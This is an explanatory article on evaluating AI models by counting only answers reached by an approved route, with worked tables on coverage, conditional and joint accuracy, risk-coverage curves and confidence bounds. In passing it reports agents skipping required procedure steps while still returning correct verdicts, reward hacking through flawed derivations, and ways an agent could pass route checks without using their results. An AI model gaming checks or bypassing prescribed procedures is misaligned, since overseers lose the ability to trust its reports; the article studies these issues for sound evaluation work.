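# Scoring AI models only on answers reached by an approved route, and what the coverage figure hides

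## What it means to count only answers reached by an approved route

Most tests of AI models compare the final answer with a key and ignore everything that came before it. Some tests count a correct answer only if the model reached it by an approved route, meaning a procedure, derivation or form of proof that the evaluator accepts. A checker decides whether the output followed that route. It can be a matching rule, a log of the model's actions, a second model acting as judge, a human reader, or the core program of a proof assistant (software that verifies formal mathematical proofs). Evaluators use this kind of scoring for written solutions in maths and physics, for fact-checking, and for agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

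The approved-route condition is meant to exclude correct answers that an agent reached without following the procedure. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated office jobs, each with a written operating procedure and a set of tools. One of the jobs is to vet a business customer. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models this job with the whole procedure in the prompt, and 31% to 49% of each model's correct verdicts came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. They describe these as runs in which the agent received the case, ran none of the required checks, and returned the right verdict, but the rule they applied is looser and includes any run in which the agent called fewer than half of the expected tools. Ordinary accuracy gives these runs full marks, though an auditor would not.

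### Four figures from one table

Each attempt is classified by whether its answer is correct and whether its output passed the checker. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides real counts. In the study, three frontier models wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. In this example, a solution follows the approved route if none of its steps makes a false claim.

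| | No false step | A false step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 | 83 |
| Total | 130 | 107 | 237 |

Four figures follow from the table:

- Raw accuracy (A) is the share of all attempts with a correct answer, whatever the route: 154 of 237, or 65%.
- Coverage (C) is the share of all attempts that pass the checker: 130 of 237, or 55%.
- Conditional accuracy (Q) is the share of correct answers among the attempts that pass: 130 of 130, or 100%.
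- Joint accuracy (J) is the share of all attempts that are both correct and on the approved route. It always equals C × Q, and here it is 55%.

The 24 solutions in the top middle cell are off-route correct answers.

An evaluator who reported only the conditional figure could truthfully claim 100% accuracy on some of the hardest physics questions while excluding 45% of the solutions. The 100% is also true almost by definition, because a solution normally ends by stating its answer, and a wrong answer is a false claim that keeps the solution from passing.

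The bottom left cell has cases in it when the approved route is a procedure rather than a chain of true statements. Schabert and Peters found a clear example in another SOP-Bench job, inspecting warehouse packages. A bug made the barcode tool disagree with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure exactly could score at most 58.7%. An agent given the procedure one step at a time did follow it, and scored 45%. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the same model ignored the tool, read the barcode result directly from the input data, and scored 57%. Schabert and Peters dropped this job from their main results, but it shows that following the route can conflict with getting the answer right.

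Published names for these figures are unreliable, and the denominator is the reliable way to tell which one a paper reports. Schabert and Peters describe their main score as accuracy "conditioned on process adherence" but divide by all trials, which makes it joint accuracy. Nandi and colleagues report a true conditional rate, though their condition is only that the agent marked the task as complete. On an email-sorting job, one of their agents marked 60% of the tasks as complete and got all of those right, so its conditional rate was 100% and its joint rate was 60%.

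### Why anyone scores the route

The obvious worry is that a model can be right by luck. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach a correct answer through memorisation, a spurious correlation, or errors that happen to cancel. One of the physics questions asked whether a particular parameter of a violin goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its justification was about an amplitude. The question was about a resonance frequency, which also goes down, because the mute adds mass.

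But such luck was rare. Yeadon and colleagues checked all 24 off-route correct answers and found only two in which the argument for the answer failed. In eight others, the false step was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven false steps were side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the answer. A strict no-false-step rule therefore rejected 22 serviceable solutions along with the two lucky ones. The sample is small, and Yeadon and colleagues kept only exact-match questions to make guessing hard, so lucky answers are presumably more common on multiple-choice tests. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, shows a similar mixture. Of the reasoning traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still ended in the right answer, sometimes because the model used memorised knowledge that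 matched the answer key and sometimes because it corrected itself.

Other evaluators care about the route because somebody has to inspect it. Organisations in regulated fields, for example, need to know which checks ran. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a user can hardly rely on an answer to a factual question without seeing its sources, and that in teaching the working is of interest in itself. They also note that a teacher can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but that this leaves in bad working that reaches a right answer. One of their models, asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct answer, 12.

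For some tasks, nobody can grade the outcome in time, or at all. The best-known general argument for looking at process starts with these tasks.

### The argument over supervising process

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps that people can understand, and supervise each one. Outcome data is hard or impossible to get for a forecast about the next thirty years, a policy decision or a piece of theoretical research, so people have to judge whether the work has the right structure. People already do this. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had watched many similar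 telescopes unfold.

The essay's other argument is that outcome measures can be gamed. Any measurable outcome is a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system optimised for the proxy will eventually raise it by whatever means are easiest, including corrupting the sensors or institutions that measure it. Uesato and colleagues describe the mechanism more exactly. If a person rates each action on its own, the system gets no reward for the action's later effects on that person's judgement, so training does not select for those effects, though they may still occur.

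Both arguments concern how to build and train systems, and the experiments give uneven evidence on whether they also apply to scoring. Uesato and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and measured trace error, the share of correct answers with a mistake somewhere in the working, or (A − J) / A in the notation above. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right had a final-answer error of 23.5% and a trace error of 19.8%. One trained to imitate human-written solutions had a final-answer error of 22.3% and a trace error of 11.4%. The raters disagreed a good deal about what counted as a mistake, and the ranges for the two trace errors overlap. Still, if the point estimates are roughly right, raw accuracy barely reflected a large difference in the quality of the working.

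OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two reward models, which are models trained to score solutions. One was trained on final answers and the other on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. When each picked the best of many candidate solutions, the step-trained model chose a correct one for 78.2% of a test set of 500 competition-style problems. On recent science and maths exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. Because the two training sets differed in size and selection, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, using the large step-trained model as the labeller, and training on step labels again gave better results. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), called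 this a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but said it was unknown how far the result extended beyond maths.

This is good evidence for giving feedback on steps, but weaker evidence for scoring by route, because Lightman and colleagues judged both reward models by final answers throughout. One of their side results is more relevant. Grading by final answer alone rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning, which make poor training data. The outcome-trained reward model improved noticeably when the large model's judgement of the whole solution replaced that grading. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that labels derivations and results separately, also warns that rewarding right results from flawed derivations encourages reward hacking, where a model learns to collect the reward without doing the task properly.

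One objection is that a correct answer reached by an unlisted method is still correct. Uesato and colleagues grant much of this. They write that final-answer error is a fairly complete measure of performance where a program or a quick look can validate the final answer. Their example is computer chip layout, where developers can optimise directly for power consumption and area, while a process-based approach would need detailed expert knowledge of how to design a layout. Such an approach would also presumably mark down a good layout that no expert had thought of. Commenters on the Ought essay made similar points. One doubted that people have the right processes to prescribe, and feared that fixed ones would limit a model's creativity. Another thought that scarce human supervision might do more good if it went into specifying the outcome better. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves concede that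 in vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced the structured ones.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the evaluator can verify the answer without the route. If so, checking the route adds little evidence of correctness and mostly removes right answers from the count, and the remaining reasons to do it are audit and training. If not, the route may be most of the available evidence. In both cases, the second part of the objection still applies, because the evaluator's list of approved routes may be incomplete.

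### FEVER, an early example

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset that contains 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning. A system had to label each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, it also had to return the Wikipedia sentences that justified the verdict, and the verdict counted only if those sentences included at least one complete set of evidence recorded by the annotators. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, saying that this county is the most populous. A system that labelled the claim "supported" but returned only one of these sentences received no credit.

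The dataset paper's own system scored 50.91% without the evidence requirement and 31.87% with it, so about 63% of its correct labels met the requirement. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition later that year, which 23 teams entered, on a reserved part of the data. The winning system scored 68.21% on labels alone and 64.21% with evidence, so 94% of its correct labels met the requirement. This stricter score is also joint accuracy, because the organisers divided by all claims, although they called it label accuracy "conditioned on" complete evidence.

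The rule required no evidence for claims that lacked enough information. These made up a third of the test set, so a system that gave every claim this label would have scored 33.33% without finding a source. One entry came close to doing this. It retrieved 0.01% of the required evidence and scored 30.20%, above the organisers' baseline of 27.45%.

The evidence lists were also incomplete, which matters more for the objection about unlisted methods. Regular annotators found only 72.36% of the evidence that more expert colleagues found without time limits. The authors examined 961 claims on which their system had failed. In 21.85% of them, the system had retrieved new evidence that no annotator had recorded, though not all of these failures were unjust, since the label was wrong in some. After the competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that entrants had submitted for 618 claims and identified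 308 further valid sets. The organisers had foreseen this and planned to add the new sets to the test data. An evaluator who never checks the rejected outputs would not learn that the list was incomplete.

### Valid, prescribed, or actually used

The word "approved" can stand for three different demands, and much confusion comes from running them together.

An evaluator may want either a valid route, with true steps and sound inferences, or a prescribed one. Yeadon and colleagues checked for validity, as did the labellers in the OpenAI study, who judged whether each step was correct and reasonable. Any sound derivation passes such a test, however unusual. The customer check requires a prescribed route, so an agent that reaches the verdict by a different sound inference still fails. FEVER was meant to test for valid evidence but measured something closer to prescribed evidence, because an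 automatic scorer could only test for a match with the list. OpenAI's announcement blurs this distinction when it says that step feedback encourages a model to follow a "human-approved process". The labellers approved individual steps, which is much less restrictive than prescribing a procedure.

The hardest requirement is that the written reasoning reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers usually call this faithful reasoning. (*GRACE* instead calls a step faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, which is a kind of validity.) A model that remembers an answer and then writes out the textbook derivation has produced a valid route, and perhaps the prescribed one, but it did not use that derivation to reach the answer. A reader cannot detect this from the text alone. Uesato and colleagues warn that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of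 which happens in the network's activations.

The evidence is somewhat better for agents, because a log records whether a tool call took place, though not why the agent reached its verdict. The test Schabert and Peters used compares the names of the tools called with the names expected. It ignores the order of the calls, their arguments, and whether the agent used the results. An agent could therefore pass by running every required check on a customer, ignoring the results, and returning the verdict it would have given anyway.

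## How accuracy, coverage and calibration fit together

Whatever a checker demands, it sorts the attempts into two piles, and the same arithmetic connects the scores.

### Two identities

Suppose n of a model's N attempts pass the checker, and k of those n are correct. Then coverage C is n/N, conditional accuracy Q is k/n and joint accuracy J is k/N. Multiplying the first two cancels n:

J = C × Q

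Raw accuracy also counts the off-route correct answers. If there are m of them, A = (k + m)/N. Write W for accuracy off the route, which is m/(N − n). Off-route correct answers then make up (1 − C) × W of all attempts, and

A = C × Q + (1 − C) × W

In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, W was 24 of 107, or 22%, and the off-route term contributed 10 of the 65 percentage points of raw accuracy.

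Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, test models that answer questions about images. Their checker is very lenient, passing any output from which a scoring rule can extract a valid answer option. They count an output with no usable answer as wrong, which sets W to zero, so they write the identity as A = C × Q and their "overall accuracy" is joint accuracy.

They also use the product to explain changes in the score. A change in joint accuracy equals the change in coverage times average conditional accuracy, plus the change in conditional accuracy times average coverage. One model, Nemotron, scored 57.0% on a set of science questions when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and 76.5% when it asked for the answer alone. About 17.5 of those 19.5 points came from coverage, because more outputs contained a readable answer, and about 2 came from conditional accuracy. When they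 made another model, LaViDa, write its output in short blocks, its conditional accuracy rose from 41.9% to 43.4%, but its joint accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8% because 8.4% of the outputs no longer yielded an answer.

The identity also shows how retries raise joint accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses systems that draw several candidate answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. It uses "coverage" differently, to mean the chance that at least one candidate is correct. If each attempt at a question passes with probability C, independently of the others, then at least one of t attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − C)^t, and the chance of an accepted correct answer is Q times that. If an attempt passes 30% of the time and passing answers are right 97% of the time, one attempt gives a 29.1% chance of an accepted correct answer, and five give 80.7%. More attempts bring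 the chance closer to 97% but never above it. The gain over a whole benchmark would be smaller, because attempts rarely pass on some questions. Still, two joint accuracies are comparable only if both systems had the same number of attempts.

### Two models that swap places

Here are two invented models, each with 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the approved route | 900 | 300 |
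| Correct among them | 810 | 291 |
| Attempts off the route | 100 | 700 |
| Correct among them | 30 | 560 |
| Coverage (C) | 90% | 30% |
| Conditional accuracy (Q) | 90% | 97% |
| Accuracy off the route (W) | 30% | 80% |
| Joint accuracy (J) | 81% | 29.1% |
| Raw accuracy | 84% | 85.1% |

Model B leads by 7 points on conditional accuracy, Model A leads by 52 on joint accuracy, and the two nearly tie on raw accuracy. All three figures are correct, and each suits a different user. A hospital that forwards every rejected case to a doctor might reasonably prefer Model B, while an office that needs as many compliant, correct files as possible should take Model A. Someone who does not care about the route has little reason to prefer either. In Kim and Choi's split, Model A's joint lead comes from its coverage, which adds 56.1 points, while its lower conditional accuracy subtracts 4.2.

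The table assumes that somebody graded the off-route answers. Many evaluations skip this because those answers cannot score. W could then be anything from 0 to 100%, so raw accuracy lies between J and J + (1 − C), a range 1 − C wide. For Model A the range is 81% to 91%, which is still informative. For Model B it is 29.1% to 99.1%, so the model could be failing about seven questions in ten or getting nearly all of them right.

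An evaluator cannot close the gap by assuming that W equals Q, because the questions on which a model passes tend to differ from the rest. Grading a random sample of the off-route answers works much better. If 80 of 100 sampled answers from Model B were right, its raw accuracy would be within about 6 points of 85%, at 95% confidence.

W also shows whether the checker separates right answers from wrong ones. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a system that certifies some answers and declines the others, calls for a large difference in accuracy between the two groups and concludes that verification contributes nothing if their accuracy is about equal. The difference is 60 points for Model A's checker but only 17 for Model B's. Most of the answers Model B's checker rejects are correct. The size of the difference is a good test of a checker meant to catch errors, but a poor test of a compliance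 check, which is meant to establish that the required steps took place.

### Risk-coverage curves

Many checkers have adjustable strictness. A looser setting usually raises coverage and lowers conditional accuracy, so any single pair of coverage and accuracy figures partly reflects the chosen setting.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the theory of this trade-off to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may reject an input. It defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that gives the answer and one that determines whether to accept the input. Coverage is the average acceptance rate, and risk is the average loss on accepted inputs. If every error counts as 1, risk is 1 − Q. Researchers now usually call the general approach selective prediction. It withholds answers that are too uncertain, whereas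 approved-route scoring rejects answers because of how the model reached them, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

El-Yaniv and Wiener were especially interested in the extreme case of zero risk. A system can always reach it by rejecting everything, so they asked how much a learner can answer while guaranteeing no errors. They assumed noise-free data and a perfect rule among the candidates. The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits its training examples and answers only when all of them agree. The perfect rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. With a finite list of candidates, the share of inputs that this learner might have to reject shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This guarantee on coverage can disappear when the list is infinite. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or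 flat surface, some distributions of inputs force any learner with guaranteed zero risk to reject everything. A conditional accuracy of 100% therefore implies no minimum coverage, even with noise-free data.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers as the acceptance rule loosens. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked an image classifier's answers by the network's score for its top choice and accepted those above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate fell from 5.7% at 98% coverage to 2.6% at 90% and 0.9% at 79%, so rejecting about a fifth of the answers removed most of the errors.

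Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to sort the answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and average the results. Suppose one of four answers is wrong. If the wrong answer ranks last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the area is 0.06. If it ranks first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area is 0.52. Raw accuracy is 75% in both cases, so the areas differ only because of the ranking.

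The area can hide how a method performs at individual settings. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), a paper on selective training updates, warns that the area is meaningful only over a stated range of coverage that the compared methods share, and that it should not replace a table of the individual settings. In the paper's experiments, the strictest setting reduced the risk to 1.1% but missed the minimum coverage in every run.

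### Why a yes-or-no checker gives one point

A checker that only passes or fails an output puts the system at a single point, with coverage C and risk 1 − Q, and offers no threshold to adjust. An evaluator could still change coverage at random, without using any information about which answers are better. Accepting a random half of the passing answers would halve coverage and, on average, leave the risk unchanged. Adding rejected answers at random would move the system in a straight line from J towards raw accuracy.

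A reproduction study offers real data on this. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tested a check on written reasoning that Zhao had proposed earlier that year. At each step of a solution, the model finishes the problem five times from that point, and the software measures how much the five answers disagree. The solution passes if the disagreement never rises from one step to the next. Cochran also counted the rises, which turns the yes-or-no check into a graded one. The counts for one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,296 grade-school maths problems give this curve:

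| Rises allowed | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| At most one | 88.7% | 87.1% | 77.2% |
| At most two | 97.4% | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Any number | 100% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The original check yields only the top row, so an evaluator who used it alone would not know that allowing a single rise brings in another third of the problems and lowers conditional accuracy by 1.7 points. On a harder set of competition problems, the strict check passed 14.6% of the same model's solutions. Of the solutions that passed, 74% were correct, compared with 46.5% of the rest, so joint accuracy was about 11% while raw accuracy was 50.5%. A model trained to write long chains of reasoning passed on 3 of 500 competition problems, too few to estimate conditional accuracy.

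A pass-or-fail check doesn't rank the answers within either group, so the area under the curve also depends on how the analyst breaks ties. Cochran broke them at random, repeatedly, and compared the check with a simpler signal, the disagreement at the final step alone. The simpler signal did better in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark over the full curve, and in six of eight when the curve stopped at 73.7% coverage. Zhao's paper had not stated the coverage range it used.

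Many route checkers have a hidden adjustable setting like this. Schabert and Peters, for example, set their limit at half of the expected tools, but they could have chosen 40% or 90%. Reporting the score at several limits would give a short curve instead of a single number.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe a case much like the two invented models. One system answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the cautious system gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, while the other gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which system is better at knowing when to decline, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

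Their remedy is to compare risk at matched coverage, which means tightening the adjustable system's threshold until it answers the same share of questions as the fixed one, and then comparing error rates. For the invented models, this means comparing accuracy on the 300 on-route answers in which Model A is most confident with Model B's 97%. The result can't be worked out from the table. Model A has 810 correct and 90 wrong on-route answers, so its top 300 could be anywhere from 70% to 100% correct, depending on how well its confidence ranks them. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the expected figure would be 90%.

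Comparing models at the same coverage can change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to say "I don't know" with ordinary models whose answers were filtered by a separate confidence score. At matched coverage, TruthRL, a well-known training method, had the lower average risk. But with a strong confidence score, the filter was just as good at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84.6% of the answers it withheld had been wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. The trained models' remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

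In his study, Cochran planned to compare the pass-or-fail check with a learned filter at equal coverage, but many solutions had tied scores and the filter accepted them in whole blocks. On the grade-school maths test, it covered 87.3% of the problems instead of the intended 59.3%, and the comparison showed no clear benefit on any model or benchmark. When he rescored the same records at exactly equal coverage, the filter reduced the error rate among accepted answers by 1.4 points on the grade-school problems and 15.5 on the competition problems, both statistically distinguishable from zero.

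When two systems have different coverage, they can be compared at the same coverage only if at least one has an adjustable threshold for accepting answers. If both use pass-or-fail checkers, whoever compares them has to decide how much a wrong answer matters relative to no answer.

### Putting a price on mistakes

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule with one parameter, τ (tau), between 0 and 1. A correct accepted answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and a decline earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it earns p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ on average, which simplifies to p − τ. So τ is the break-even probability, above which accepting an answer scores better on average than declining. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so it takes almost six correct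 answers to offset one wrong one.

Averaged over all attempts, the rule becomes

U = C × (Q − τ)

To apply the utility U to approved-route scoring, we treat every off-route answer as a decline. At τ = 0, U equals joint accuracy, so joint accuracy treats a wrong accepted answer as no worse than a rejected one. That may be fine for a maths benchmark, but it is hard to defend for a system that approves bank customers.

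For Model A, U = 0.9 × (0.90 − τ), and for Model B, U = 0.3 × (0.97 − τ). The two are equal when 0.81 − 0.9τ = 0.291 − 0.3τ, which gives τ = 0.865. At that value, one mistake cancels about 6.4 correct answers. Below it, Model A is the better choice because its higher coverage outweighs its higher error rate. Above it, Model B is better. Above τ = 0.90, Model A does worse than a system that declines everything, and above 0.97 so does Model B.

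Real systems do fall below that floor. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open model, on short factual questions at τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85. Their best method was a separately trained selector that decided which answers to release. Compared with a simpler confidence filter, it raised average coverage on a trivia set from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions that it wasn't tuned for, 43% of the released answers were wrong and the average utility was negative, so answering nothing would have scored higher. The simpler filter did even worse on that set. The grading was strict about wording and rejected some valid answers, but correcting the cases that a reviewer checked did not make the utility positive.

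Conditional accuracy can be high even when a filter releases almost no answers. In the same study, the simpler filter released 2 of its 2,000 trivia answers at τ = 0.85. Both were correct, so its conditional accuracy was 100%.

### Calibration as a promise about accepted answers

Two answers are too few to rely on, even if both are correct. Calibration helps determine how many would be enough. It is the agreement between stated and observed reliability. For a system that accepts some answers and rejects others, this means keeping errors within a stated limit, for example that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong.

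A system can meet such a promise and still be bad at selecting answers. Luo and colleagues stress that calibration and selective prediction are separate goals. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help choose among answers. If a model instead attaches 51% to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. Calibration also doesn't measure coverage. If Model B's true accuracy were the observed 97%, it would meet a promise of 95% accuracy but still leave 70% of the questions without an accepted answer.

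Observed rates are uncertain, however, so testing a promise requires an upper limit on the true error rate. The standard tool is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, introduced in 1934. If k of n accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the true error rate at which the binomial probability of seeing k or fewer errors is 5%. Any higher rate would make so few errors even less likely. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. Scholz (2007) derives it by direct argument in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*.

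With no errors, the calculation fits on one line. The probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − r)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound r is 78% for the two trivia answers and 13.9% for 20 error-free answers, so a model that gets 20 answers right could still have an error rate of almost one in seven. To promise an error rate under 5%, the evaluator needs 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 93 with one error. To promise a rate under 1%, the evaluator needs 299 with no errors. The rule of three approximates the bound for n error-free answers as 3/n.

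These counts are of accepted answers, so reaching them takes more attempts when coverage is lower. Collecting 59 accepted answers takes about 66 attempts at 90% coverage, 197 at 30% and 5,900 at 1%. Only the accepted answers need grading, but the model has to produce every attempt and the checker has to examine it, which is a serious burden when the checker is a physicist.

Model B made 9 errors in 300 accepted answers, an observed error rate of 3%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its true error rate is about 5.2%. Even after testing it on 1,000 questions, its developer could not claim with 95% confidence that the error rate was under 5%.

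By the same arithmetic, error rates can't be guaranteed for small groups of questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) wanted a separate guarantee for each kind of question, and excluded any group with fewer than 30 examples. They set a limit of 10% on the error rate, and it takes 29 answers with no errors to show with 95% confidence that this limit is met. A benchmark that reports conditional accuracy by subject will often have fewer than 29 accepted answers in some subjects.

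### Why choosing the threshold afterwards breaks the bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to an acceptance rule fixed before anyone looks at the errors. For such a rule, the chance that the bound is too low is at most 5%. That guarantee no longer holds if an evaluator tries 20 thresholds on the same graded answers and keeps the loosest one whose bound is under the limit, because this search favours thresholds that look safer than they are by chance. If the 20 results were independent and every threshold were slightly too risky, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can easily exceed 5%.

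One remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and compute the bound on another. The other is to make each bound stricter to account for the number of thresholds tried. The theorem in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested with an allowed failure probability of δ/K, where δ is the total, say 5%. The chance that any of the K bounds is too low is then at most δ, so the evaluator may pick whichever passing threshold has the most coverage. However, the paper's printed algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration answers themselves and uses δ without dividing by K, so someone who copied it would not get the theorem's guarantee.

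*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) divides δ among 20 candidate thresholds and has the system decline everything if none passes. With δ at 5%, each candidate gets 0.25%, and the number of error-free answers needed to promise an error rate under 5% rises from 59 to 117. Geifman and El-Yaniv needed fewer tests because they halved the range of possible thresholds at each step. With about 5,000 graded images, they ran only 13 tests and divided δ by 13. Researchers have since built certified threshold rules for proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

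How much the correction matters in practice depends on how close the system's error rate is to the limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which calibrates a language model that judges answers, reports that the correction barely reduced coverage on two easier question sets but reduced it considerably on two harder ones, where the error rate was already near the limit. Even without the correction, the search kept the error rate under control in those experiments. But when Salem and colleagues used a standard uncorrected rule, which picked the loosest passing threshold out of 100, it exceeded the 10% error limit in 9% to 11% of trials instead of the intended maximum of 5%. They blame the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which they say makes the bound loose, but a loose bound should produce fewer violations. The uncorrected search is a more likely cause, along with chance variation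 in the test half of the data, which they also counted as violations.

Correcting for the search does not help if the questions change, because all these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions between calibration and testing, the standard rule exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials.

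A yes-or-no checker with fixed rules has no threshold to search, so its evaluator can use the full 5% on a single test. The evaluator loses that advantage by reading the wrong answers that passed, tightening the rules until those answers fail, and then computing the bound on the same attempts. This is also a search, and nobody can count the rules the evaluator might have tried, so there is no K to divide the 5% by and the revised checker has to be tested on new attempts.

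## Which questions drop out, and how that shifts the score

An error bound on accepted answers applies only to questions like the ones that produced those answers, and such questions are rarely a random sample of the benchmark. If a model follows the approved route mostly on easy questions, its accuracy on accepted answers reflects performance on an easier test than the one the evaluator set.

### The gap as a covariance

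Give each attempt two marks. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be 1 if the attempt is on the approved route and 0 if it isn't. The average of Y is raw accuracy A, and the average of R is coverage C. The average of their product is joint accuracy J, because the product is 1 only when both marks are. Since Q = J/C,

Q − A = (J − A × C) / C

If correctness and route-following were unrelated, J would equal A × C. The difference between J and A × C is the covariance of the two marks, so

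Q − A = Cov(correct, on route) / P(on route)

In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, J was 54.85% and A × C was 35.64%, so the covariance, J − A × C, is 0.1921. Dividing that by the coverage of 0.5485 gives 0.35, which is the 35-point gap between the conditional score of 100% and the raw score of 65%.

Pan and Pan (2026) derive the same identity for a related filter in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any data, so it gives the size of the gap but not its cause. The gap also equals (1 − C) × (Q − W), where W is accuracy on answers that didn't follow the approved route. At 95% coverage, the gap therefore can't exceed 5 percentage points in either direction, but at 30% coverage it could reach 70.

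### A route that does nothing

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. A model gets 95% of the easy questions right and follows the approved route on 80% of them. On the hard questions, it gets 50% right and follows the route on 20%. Within each group, the model is equally accurate whether or not it follows the route.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
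| Correct | 475 | 250 | 725 |
| On the route | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct and on the route | 380 | 50 | 430 |
| Accuracy on the route | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Accuracy off the route | 95% | 50% | 59% |

Conditional accuracy is 86% and raw accuracy is 72.5%. The 13.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, because easy ones make up half of the benchmark but four-fifths of the attempts that followed the approved route. The gap is the same size whether this pattern is an accident or the model has learned to avoid hard questions.

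*Theoria* proposes testing a checker by measuring whether there is a large difference in accuracy between the answers it accepts and those it declines. The checker in this example would also do well on that test, with a difference of 27 points, although it has only separated easy questions from hard ones.

The gap can also go the other way, because an agent might skip the procedure when a case looks obvious and follow it when in doubt. If the model in the example followed the route on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, its conditional accuracy would be 59%, 13.5 points below its raw accuracy.

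Selection can also rank a less accurate model first. A hypothetical Model Z gets 97% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones right, and follows the route on 80% of both. It is more accurate than the model in the table, Model X, on both kinds of question and follows the route at least as often, yet its conditional accuracy is 76%, against 86% for Model X.

### Confounding and collider bias

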